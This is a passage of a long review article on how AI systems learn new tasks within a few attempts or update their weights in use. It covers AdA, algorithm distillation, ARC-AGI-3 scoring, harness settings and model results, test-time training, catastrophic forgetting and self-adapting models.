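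These results support the adaptation claim for learning by trial and error, at least within XLand. The prior cost was enormous. Suppose that a new agent could learn each task from scratch in 100,000 steps, the amount BBF uses for an Atari game. AdA uses at most 3,900 steps in 13 attempts, so its training would break even in trial and error after

125,000,000,000 / (100,000 − 3,900) ≈ 1.3 million tasks

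If learning from scratch took 10 million steps per task, AdA would break even after about 12,500 tasks. AdA also clears its memory after every task, so it can't use what it learned on one task to learn the next, which the accumulation claim would require it to do.

AdA explores less deliberately than Wang and colleagues' agent, which gave up reward on its first pull. AdA receives the number of remaining attempts as an input, but its first-attempt scores were almost identical whether it had one attempt or eight. It experiments because it can't reach the goal otherwise, and it shows no sign of sacrificing early reward when it has more attempts left. The Adaptive Agents Team notes that this might be the best strategy for XLand, but that training may also have discouraged such sacrifices by giving later reward less weight.

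### What happened with less size, memory or variety

The researchers varied one feature of the training at a time, using smaller runs than the main one.

| Feature | Range tested | Effect on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer weights | 6 to 265 million | Larger networks did better, especially with more attempts, but 57 million was best for a fixed amount of computation |
| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memory helped, even when every attempt fitted into a shorter one |
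| Training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool was better, and the difference was greater for a larger network |
| Landscapes | One empty room or 4,000 worlds | In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million weights did worse; with varied worlds, size kept helping up to at least 75 million |
| Choice of tasks | Random or curriculum | Random choice was much worse |
| Attempts per task in training | Up to 6 or up to 24 | With 6, improvement stopped after 13 attempts; with 24 and a longer memory, it continued for over 30 minutes |

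The comparison of landscapes fits Turnbull and Simon's finding that the number of training tasks matters less than how well they represent their family. The empty room had 250 million combinations of starting positions and games, more than the 200 million tasks in the varied worlds, yet increasing network size stopped helping much sooner in the empty room. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two groups of agents had learned from different teachers.

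When DeepMind lengthened AdA's memory but still trained it with at most six attempts, performance didn't improve. Training with up to 24 attempts helped even with the original memory, and helped more with the longer one. This suggests that a longer context doesn't automatically produce better learning.

### Copying an algorithm as it improves

RL² and AdA learn to explore because they receive reward for doing it well. Laskin, Wang and colleagues obtained a similar ability purely through imitation in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022).

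1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns many separate tasks from scratch, and the researchers save the full history of each, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilled ones.
2. A transformer receives part of a history and learns to predict the next action.
3. The researchers fix the transformer's weights and let it act in a new task, with its own actions and rewards as context.

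Play improves during each history, so the transformer has to predict slightly better play than its context contains. When it acts on those predictions, its own play improves too. This worked well only when the context held two to four attempts, because progress isn't visible in a much shorter context. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to learn new tasks, because an expert already knows where the goal is and its records contain no examples of searching for it.

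One test used a dark room of 9 by 9 squares with an invisible key and an invisible door. Each placement of the key and door is a separate task, which gives 81² = 6,561 tasks, and the training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer came close to the best possible performance on test tasks, most of which it had not seen in training.

The transformer also learned from less experience than the algorithm it had copied, although the original reached slightly higher scores in the end. The training data helps explain the faster learning. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt from each history, so each attempt in the data showed ten attempts' worth of progress over the last. This produced a faster version of a known method, which falls well short of the new learning method that the replacement claim calls for. Other researchers look for new methods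 with programs that search for learning rules directly.

### Tasks outside the training family

The main objection to AdA's results is that the same program generated the training pool and all 1,000 tasks in the larger test. DeepMind kept the training games out of the test and set the test tasks in new landscapes, but the games and landscapes were of the same kinds. The hand-made tasks are a better test of transfer, but they still use XLand's physics, its few shapes and colours, and the same kinds of rule. AdA also receives its goal as a code of six numbers, so it couldn't attempt an ordinary video game without changes to the network.

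AdA's failures suggest that it depends heavily on what XLand usually contains. AdA struggled with the task that required one object to push others, and DeepMind notes that such situations are extremely rare in training. The researchers also let AdA watch demonstrations from its own camera position, which it had never done in training. Demonstrations from another agent often helped with short routes and simple rules. Expert human demonstrations helped on some of the six tasks where the researchers tried them, but never enabled AdA to solve a task it could not already solve.

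Simpler experiments had mixed results. Duan and colleagues trained an agent in 5-by-5 mazes and tested it in 9-by-9 ones. It remembered enough from its first attempt to shorten its average successful route from 180 steps to 152. But its second route was longer than its first in 29% of the large mazes, compared with 8% of the small ones. Wang and colleagues found that training an agent on bandits in which one arm's payout revealed the other's made it worse at bandits with independent arms.

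Laskin and colleagues' bandit test shows how much the training method can matter. The best of ten arms was usually odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in testing. The distilled transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, while RL² failed to adapt. One plausible reason is that RL² earned more reward in training by favouring odd arms, whereas the copied algorithm had no such preference. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that memorised tasks can't explain the transformer's success, and that it must be running some reinforcement learning algorithm internally. That seems right, but an algorithm for choosing among ten arms may be useless for other tasks.

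### Larger models, robots and language

Later work has tried to widen the range of tasks. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) write in *Vintix II* that earlier attempts to extend algorithm distillation to several domains had limited success on unseen tasks. They trained a different kind of in-context learner, the Decision Pre-Trained Transformer, on hundreds of tasks and report clear gains on held-out tasks. In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to estimate future reward as well as choose actions, to help it learn from poor play. Its largest gains came when the training data were far from optimal.

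It's much harder to give robots this much practice. A fleet of 1,000 would have to run without a break for about six months to match AdA's 500 years. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) therefore starts with a general-purpose controller that already succeeds at its tasks some of the time. The controller practises a limited set of tasks, and the aim is for it to improve on others too. But this practice changes the controller's weights, so it's closer to further training than to AdA's learning within a few attempts.

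Language models offer another way past XLand's limits, because pretraining teaches them about far more than spheres and cubes. However, they often explore inconsistently, even on simple bandit problems, unless developers train them to explore. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the idea behind RL² by training a language model across several attempts at each task. In completely unseen environments, this model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and beat models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. A language model can also read its goal and observations as text, so unlike AdA it can at least attempt games from outside its training simulator, such as those in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

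## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games in few moves

DeepMind tested AdA in the same simulator it had trained in. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests and tests for AI systems, designed the 135 small video games of ARC-AGI-3 to resemble neither existing games nor each other. The foundation doesn't tell players the rules or the goal, and it counts the moves they need to win. ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct published comparison of how much experience people and heavily trained models need in a new environment. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another, where it won most levels in fewer moves than a typical person. The model needed little trial and error but a lot of computation, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how well its training had prepared it for such games.

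### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, set out the idea behind the games in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills, relative to its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure, because developers with unlimited training data can raise it as far as they like. AlphaZero's skill at chess, for example, is weak evidence of how well it would cope with a game it had never practised.

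Each puzzle in Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, has a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so stored answers don't help. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles with a brute-force search over combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did poorly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

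Leading models now score above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, but some of that skill may also come from training data. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the model has practised on something close to almost any test puzzle. The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. In one of its tests, Google's Gemini 3 received grids of numbers and called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt hadn't mentioned them.

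### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. Players know which actions are available, and a model's prompt includes that it is playing a game and should win. Players have to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. A game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

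The designers relied only on knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as knowing that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and recognisable items such as keys, which had helped Dubey and colleagues' players so much. They checked that two games really differed by testing whether one program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both. They also ran random players for up to a million moves to make sure luck alone wouldn't get anyone past the later levels.

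The foundation has published 25 of the games and keeps 110 private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and uses the other 55 for a contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, which limits how much a developer can gain by studying the public set.

### How people did

The foundation invited members of the public to 90-minute sessions in San Francisco and paid them a fee plus $5 for every game they solved. Its paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Each person had one attempt at each game, and the typical attempt lasted about seven minutes.

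ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person can finish them all. The published records cover 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players completed every level in only 145 (42%) of them. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 12 finished another.

### The scoring rule

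The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If people typically complete a level in *h* actions and the model completes it in *a*, the model's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. The human figure *h* is the median among first-time players who completed the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

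Suppose people need 10 actions for a level and a model needs 20. The model scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it needed 100 actions, it would score 1%. Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error much more than the ratio alone would.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* weights each level by its number, so the sixth level counts six times as much as the first. A model that finishes all six levels of a game with twice the human number of actions therefore scores 25%. One that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores

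(1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) ≈ 29%

Similar scores can thus come from a slow learner that gets there in the end and a fast one that fails halfway.

People who fail to finish a game also lose points under this rule. The newsletter writer Alberto claims in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, but this is hard to reconcile with the published attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from those attempts that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but its estimate is consistent with the testers having finished 42% of their games.

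### Why the early scores were so low

The best model in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. If every game had six levels, a model could score about that much by completing the first level of six of the 55 games at human speed, and no other levels.

The next models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their recorded games to find out why. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and then checked the findings by hand.

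Most often, the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. One game requires the player to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Within six moves, Opus 4.7 had seen one key turn the container and another dip it, but it never combined the two actions, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data, including Tetris, Breakout and Pong, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. Prior knowledge misled them, much as a princess on the screen had misled some of the players in Dubey and colleagues' study.

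Completing a level could reinforce a model's mistaken theory of the game. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed a forgiving first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept relying on that theory and never recovered. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but it kept considering others and didn't turn the right one into a plan.

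These are failures to learn from experience, and more moves alone wouldn't have fixed them. But scores were climbing quickly by July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July.

### What forgetting does to a learner

Some of the difficulty came from the test setup. A harness is the program that connects a model to a game. It sends the model each new picture, passes the model's move back to the game and controls what stays in the model's context. ARC Prize's official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the earlier pictures, the moves and the model's visible replies. Suppose a model concludes, after a page of reasoning, that turning an object determines which side gets painted. If its reply contains only the next move, that conclusion is gone by the next turn, and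 the model has to work it out again.

The harness also dropped the oldest part of the conversation whenever the total passed 175,000 characters. One picture has 4,096 cells (64 × 64), so at most about 42 pictures fit. People need around 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, so even a model that played as efficiently as people do would lose the start of the level before finishing it.

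OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in its context from one move to the next. Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, whereas the official harness cut it off. With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. The weights were the same in both tests, so the model was already capable of learning the games much better, but only when it could build on its earlier conclusions.

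The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's score of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The comparison is unsound because OpenAI used the easier public games, while ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on private ones.

ARC Prize had good reason to keep its harness simple, because a harness built for particular games contains its designers' insight into them. Researchers at Duke University built a more elaborate harness with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. According to The Decoder, Chollet distinguished such harnesses, in his reply to OpenAI, from general settings that a company offers to all its customers and didn't develop for the test. He accepts the general settings as long as ARC Prize reports them clearly along with the cost, but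 concedes that comparisons are less even when companies use different settings.

ARC Prize now publishes two scores, each from a different harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The Provider Adapter score seems the fairer comparison with people, since the human testers kept their memories between moves.

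### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both harnesses on the 55 private games, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
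| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting when the harness preserved its reasoning, but its scores varied widely between settings when the harness deleted it. In the latter case, Astra even scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little, plausibly because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

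Even the lower result, Astra's 62.7%, is above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. That estimate is based on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Both figures come from the run that scored 98.6%, which used the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, not from the run that scored 99.9%. The median covers only people who completed the level, so on harder levels Astra was compared with the more successful players. Most of this lead doesn't show in the score, because a level can't earn more than 1.15 however few actions the model takes.

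Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. It now reports that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play about as efficiently as people once they understand how it works.

### Rules in shorthand

Astra's visible notes give some idea of how it plays. In one game with coloured arms that grow and shrink, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Other notes record which screen position operates each control, or where the player is standing and whether it is carrying something. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, including Claude Opus 5, but found Astra's more precise and compact.

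Notes like these separate the rules of the game from its current state. Once a model has the rules, it can work out where a series of moves would lead without making them. A single unexpected result can also show that a rule is wrong. But an Atari agent trained by gradient descent needs many repetitions before its behaviour changes much. This difference is probably a large part of why Astra needs so few actions.

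Astra went further when ARC Prize let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to model the patrols' movements. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. In effect, Astra was building a simulator of a game it had just met and searching it for solutions. The human testers had no such tools, so this experiment provides little evidence of how Astra compares with people.

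The notes are only indirect evidence, because most of Astra's reasoning is hidden and a model's written notes may not reflect everything that determines its moves. If they do reflect how Astra learned, they support the hypothesis. Astra would be using algebra, programming and the habit of testing a theory, all picked up from its heavy training, to learn something new from very little experience.

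### After September

ARC Prize announced the results of its yearly contest on 4 December. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of Astra, scored 100% with the Provider Adapter harness and 70.3% with the Standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%. These figures come from a short news article, so they are less reliable than ARC Prize's own figures for September, but they suggest that Astra's earlier result was not a fluke and that models are getting better at choosing what to write down.

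The contest's winning system scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. A press release from the runner-up, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the margin as 1.4 percentage points. Contest entries run without internet access and, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, under strict limits on computation. Their results are evidence that a system can play these games well without Astra's budget. However, their designers built them for this kind of game, so part of their efficiency, like BBF's, comes from people. Faisal also mentions a network with only 76 million weights that trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Heavy pretraining is evidently not the only way to make progress on such puzzles.

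### Practice on similar games

The most serious doubt about all the recent scores is whether developers trained their models on similar games. The private games are secret, but their format has been public since July 2025, when ARC Prize released three preview games. A company could generate thousands of small grid games with hidden rules and reward its model for solving them quickly.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence that this may have happened with Claude Opus 5. The model's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. On one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have learned them in training. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did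 worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this type of game, but his results can't show what Anthropic did, and Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement.

OpenAI also had more than a year to prepare Astra after the format became public, and was running experiments on the public games in July 2026. Astra's efficiency would still be real if it had practised on thousands of grid games, because it would still have to find out which rules apply in the one it is playing. Most human testers had presumably played plenty of video games too. But such practice would make Astra's achievement more like AdA's, which was fast learning within a family of tasks that its developers had trained it on. Chollet's 2019 definition counts this practice as experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't include it.

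A good way to settle the matter would be to compare Astra with first-time human players on private games in quite a different format. If Astra still needed fewer moves, practice on similar games couldn't explain much of its lead.

### What the games leave out

ARC-AGI-3 also offers unusually good conditions for learning. Games take people minutes, the screen shows nearly everything that matters, and completing a level confirms that the player did something right. Some games hide part of their state, but the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. By contrast, a new employee may wait months to find out whether a decision was good, and may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

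ARC Prize says that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format" and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards general abilities, but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The foundation had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. According to Faisal, its next test will examine whether systems can come up with new ideas, which is closer to what the replacement claim requires.

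### Few moves, a lot of thought

The scoring rule counts moves but not computation. Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they solved it, so Astra cost about 19 times as much as a successful human player. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a player's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra cost about 500,000 times as much as that, although OpenAI's price also has to cover hardware and profit.

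Some of this computation is probably used to try out moves mentally. Byrnes argues that imagined moves should count in comparisons with people. If they do, Astra may well be less efficient than a person.

Trial and error in the new environment is the kind of brute force that has declined. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues' agent needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people. Astra plays different games, but it needs about half as many actions as people and no recorded examples of others playing them. This strongly supports the adaptation claim. Computation hasn't declined in the same way. Astra still uses a great deal of it on every game, and its abilities rest on training that used enormous amounts of data, computation, and trial and error.

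The test also provides no evidence about the accumulation claim. Astra uses what it learned on one level when it plays the next, but its notes and reasoning last only as long as the game. It begins the fifty-fifth game with the same weights it had for the first, whereas some contest entries for the older puzzles update their weights during the test.

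## Models that write what they learn into their weights

A language model's weights stay fixed in use, so the model loses whatever a user has taught it when its context ends. *Nested Learning* compares this with anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. The accumulation claim requires a more lasting memory, which researchers have tried to provide by changing the weights during use. This can work well for a single task, but over a series of tasks the models still lose much of what they learned.

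### Why further training damages old skills

The obvious approach is to continue gradient descent on the new material. This often ruins older skills. The effect is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can occur even in a network with two weights.

Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and outputs *ax* + *by* for the inputs *x* and *y*. It has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. Training now has to make it output 3 for the input (1, 0), where it currently outputs 1. Because the second input is 0, *b* has no effect on the error, so gradient descent changes only *a*, raising it to 3. The network's output for (1, 0) is now correct, but its output for (1, 1) has risen from 2 to 4.

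Weights of 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly, so the network had room for both. Gradient descent missed this solution because the new example contained no information about the old one. It would have found these weights if training had alternated between the two examples. Developers can likewise protect old skills by mixing old material into the new, but they have to store and repeat more material with each skill they add.

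In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in Qwen3, a language model with 4 billion weights. They trained it on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. Afterwards, without supplying the facts, they asked it questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

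When training repeated each fact in the same two formats, the final model correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen facts. When each fact came with 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences, the model correctly answered 46%. The original model correctly answered 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt, but its answers were marked more leniently.

A second experiment showed that how much the model forgets an earlier fact depends mainly on how it is trained on later ones. The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. The model still correctly answered 44% to 48% of the questions about the first fact if the later facts came with varied examples, but only 8% or 9% if training merely repeated them. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

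O'Neill and colleagues also looked at facts that the model had learned by repetition but could no longer answer any question about. The model still gave the original statement of such a fact a higher probability than before training, typically keeping 69% of the increase. Some of the forgetting may therefore be a failure to use stored information, which a better method might recover.

### Temporary weights for one puzzle

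A model can avoid damaging its old skills if it discards each change to its weights after using it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues tested this approach on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which language models at the time mostly failed.

1. A program takes the puzzle's solved examples and hides the answer to one of them, which turns the set into a practice puzzle. It does this for each example in turn.
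2. It makes further practice puzzles by flipping or rotating the grids and swapping colours, up to a limit of 250.
3. Gradient descent trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on the practice puzzles. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. The model solves several transformed versions of the real puzzle, and its answers vote.
5. The program starts the next puzzle with a new adapter.

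On the 400 public test puzzles, a model with 8 billion weights improved from 18.3% to 47.1%, although part of the gain came from the voting. People average about 60%. The method also helped on 27 language and reasoning tasks with ten examples each, where accuracy was 50.5% with the examples in the prompt and 57.8% after training on them by gradient descent.

This supports the adaptation claim, but people designed the updates. They used their knowledge that, for instance, rotating a grid doesn't change the puzzle's rule. The compute-heavy outer loop produced good starting weights but didn't train the model to update them well.

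Akyürek and colleagues also tried a single adapter for all the tasks. It solved fewer ARC puzzles than separate adapters, but improved results on the 27 language tasks. They suggest that the puzzles all look alike, so training on them pulls the shared weights in conflicting directions, whereas each language task comes with a statement of what to do, and learning some of them helps with others. Shared weights can therefore be useful when tasks are related and easy to tell apart. But they trained the adapter on all the tasks together, so this test didn't show whether learning a new task would have erased an old one.

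### Preparing the weights for change

Ordinary pretraining optimises weights to predict text well as they stand, not to be a good starting point for further learning. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, used an outer training loop to prepare the weights for further learning.

As their model reads a text, it predicts each token and then adjusts its weights to reduce the error. If *W*ₜ₋₁ are the weights before token *t* and *ℓ*ₜ is the loss on that token, the inner loop is

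*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − *η* ∇*ℓ*ₜ(*W*ₜ₋₁)

where ∇*ℓ*ₜ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and *η* is the step size. Ordinary pretraining looks for starting weights *W*₀ that minimise the average of *ℓ*ₜ(*W*₀). Tandon and colleagues' outer loop instead minimises the average of

*ℓ*ₜ(*W*ₜ₋₁)

which is the loss after the inner loop has already changed the weights. Starting weights score well only if they improve quickly as the model reads.

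In a small experiment that isolated the effect, the researchers removed attention from a transformer, leaving it with no memory of anything before the current token. Updating the weights during reading hardly helped when the starting weights came from ordinary training, but when they came from the new outer loop, the network performed almost as well as a transformer with full attention. This is strong evidence that an outer loop can produce a fast inner loop that works through weight changes.

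The full version has 3 billion weights and was trained on 164 billion tokens. It keeps ordinary attention over the last 8,000 tokens, and after every 1,000 tokens it updates weights in only the last quarter of its layers. Those layers also contain a second set of weights that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. On books of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text better than a transformer with full attention and processed it 2.7 times faster. Some of its advantage was present before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because its starting weights only have to suit the next stretch of text, whereas fixed weights have to suit the whole book.

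The model is very bad at remembering details. When the researchers hid a passcode in 128,000 tokens of text, the transformer with full attention found it 99% of the time and their model only 6%. Their model's weights keep what helps to predict the rest of the text, which an irrelevant number doesn't do. Training was also 3.4 times slower on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training, so the model reads faster but its outer loop takes longer. And because the weight changes last for only one document, the experiment doesn't test the accumulation claim.

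The model in *Nested Learning*, called Hope, has blocks of weights that update at several different speeds. Blocks that update often adapt quickly but also forget quickly, while those that update rarely retain knowledge for longer. If a fast block loses something that a slower one still has, the model can partly recover it. Hope also generates some of the targets for its own updates, so what it has read affects how it learns. An outer training loop sets the starting state of these blocks, and developers can avoid some of that training by starting from a pretrained model.

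Hope was more accurate than the other methods compared, including in-context learning, in three tests where new categories of text arrived in stages. One test used customers' questions to a bank. Learning categories in stages is closer to accumulating knowledge than reading one document is, but the tasks in the bank test were closely related.

### Models that write their own training material

Students often learn more from writing notes on a lecture than from rereading the transcript. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system called SEAL.

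1. The model reads a short passage and writes several versions of its implications.
2. Separate copies of the model train on these versions, one copy for each.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the version that produced the best copy, so it becomes more likely to write useful notes.

The first two steps are the inner loop, and the last two belong to the outer loop. The table shows how accurately a model with 7 billion weights answered questions about new passages after it trained on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

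| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, and the outer loop clearly made its notes more useful. The loop ran for only two rounds, each with 50 passages and five versions of the notes per passage. Testing one version took 30 to 45 seconds, so testing all 500 one after another would take about four to six hours. However, the outer loop started from a heavily trained model and needed questions with known answers for every passage, which a user who gives a model a company handbook rarely has.

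Zweiger and colleagues also let a smaller model choose the transformations and training settings for ARC puzzles, a choice people had made in the earlier work. The model's choices led to a correct solution 72.5% of the time after the outer loop, compared with 20% before it. This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested only eight puzzles and had picked ones that the right settings could solve.

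SEAL's outer loop rewarded learning but did not penalise forgetting. As the model updated itself on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), the model writes instructions for changing its own weights, and the outer loop rewards it for learning the current text and penalises it for forgetting earlier ones. The behaviour it learned on short series of texts carried over to longer ones. This is the most direct attempt to train a model to accumulate what it learns, although the model only had to remember texts, not acquire skills.

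In principle, a model could do much more than write notes. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself to do better at a task later, which could include writing new code for the software around the model. Both SEAL and this follow-up limit self-edits to training data and a few training settings, because the full range of self-edits is too large to search.

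### Copying a prompt into the weights

A model that answers well with certain information in its prompt can serve as a teacher for a copy of itself that isn't given that information. Both receive the same question, and gradient descent adjusts the copy's weights to make its probabilities for the next token match the teacher's. If this succeeds, the copy can answer as the teacher does without having the information in its prompt.

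O'Neill and colleagues tried this with their twenty facts. When the copy trained on answers the teacher had written, it later answered 13% of the questions about earlier facts. When it trained on its own answers, it answered 27% or 31%, depending on how the researchers measured the mismatch. One plausible reason is that learning from its own wording requires smaller changes to a model's weights, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. Direct training on varied examples did better, at 46%, but Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, had written those examples.

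*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a model with 8 billion weights. Each method trained the model in three stages, first on using software tools, then on financial questions, then on biology questions, with 500 examples per stage. In one method, a copy of the model from before each stage served as the teacher during that stage, which discouraged the model from drifting away from its old behaviour. Only this method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Two methods that compressed context into small or temporary weight changes learned little about new tasks.

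Keeping old knowledge is a disadvantage when it goes out of date. The same researchers collected facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and the teacher-based methods were slow to replace the old answers. Reinforcement learning adapted best, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward. A model that learns for years would have to distinguish beliefs that need replacing from those that new information doesn't mention. The eight updating methods adapt earlier ones that people designed, so the results show little about whether an outer loop could produce this ability.

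### Notes and memory files

Most people who need a model to remember something use a simpler method than changing its weights. The model or its user writes useful information in a file and puts the file into the context of the next session. This can't cause catastrophic forgetting, because the weights don't change, and people can read and correct the file. But the model has to process the file again in every session, which takes computation.

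Two of the eight methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* store what the model learns as text. In one, the model adds lessons to a playbook and deletes others. The other repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Both learned quickly. Rewriting the instructions raised the score on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. The playbook method was slightly more stable but also declined at that point. Methods that store lessons as text can therefore forget too, when instructions that suit one task interfere with another task or displace earlier instructions.

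The playbook did better when the work stayed similar. In long chains of actions in web applications, where each action changed the situation for the next, the model with a playbook and a model that trained on its experience both beat the unaided model at every length. Both still succeeded less often as the chains grew longer.

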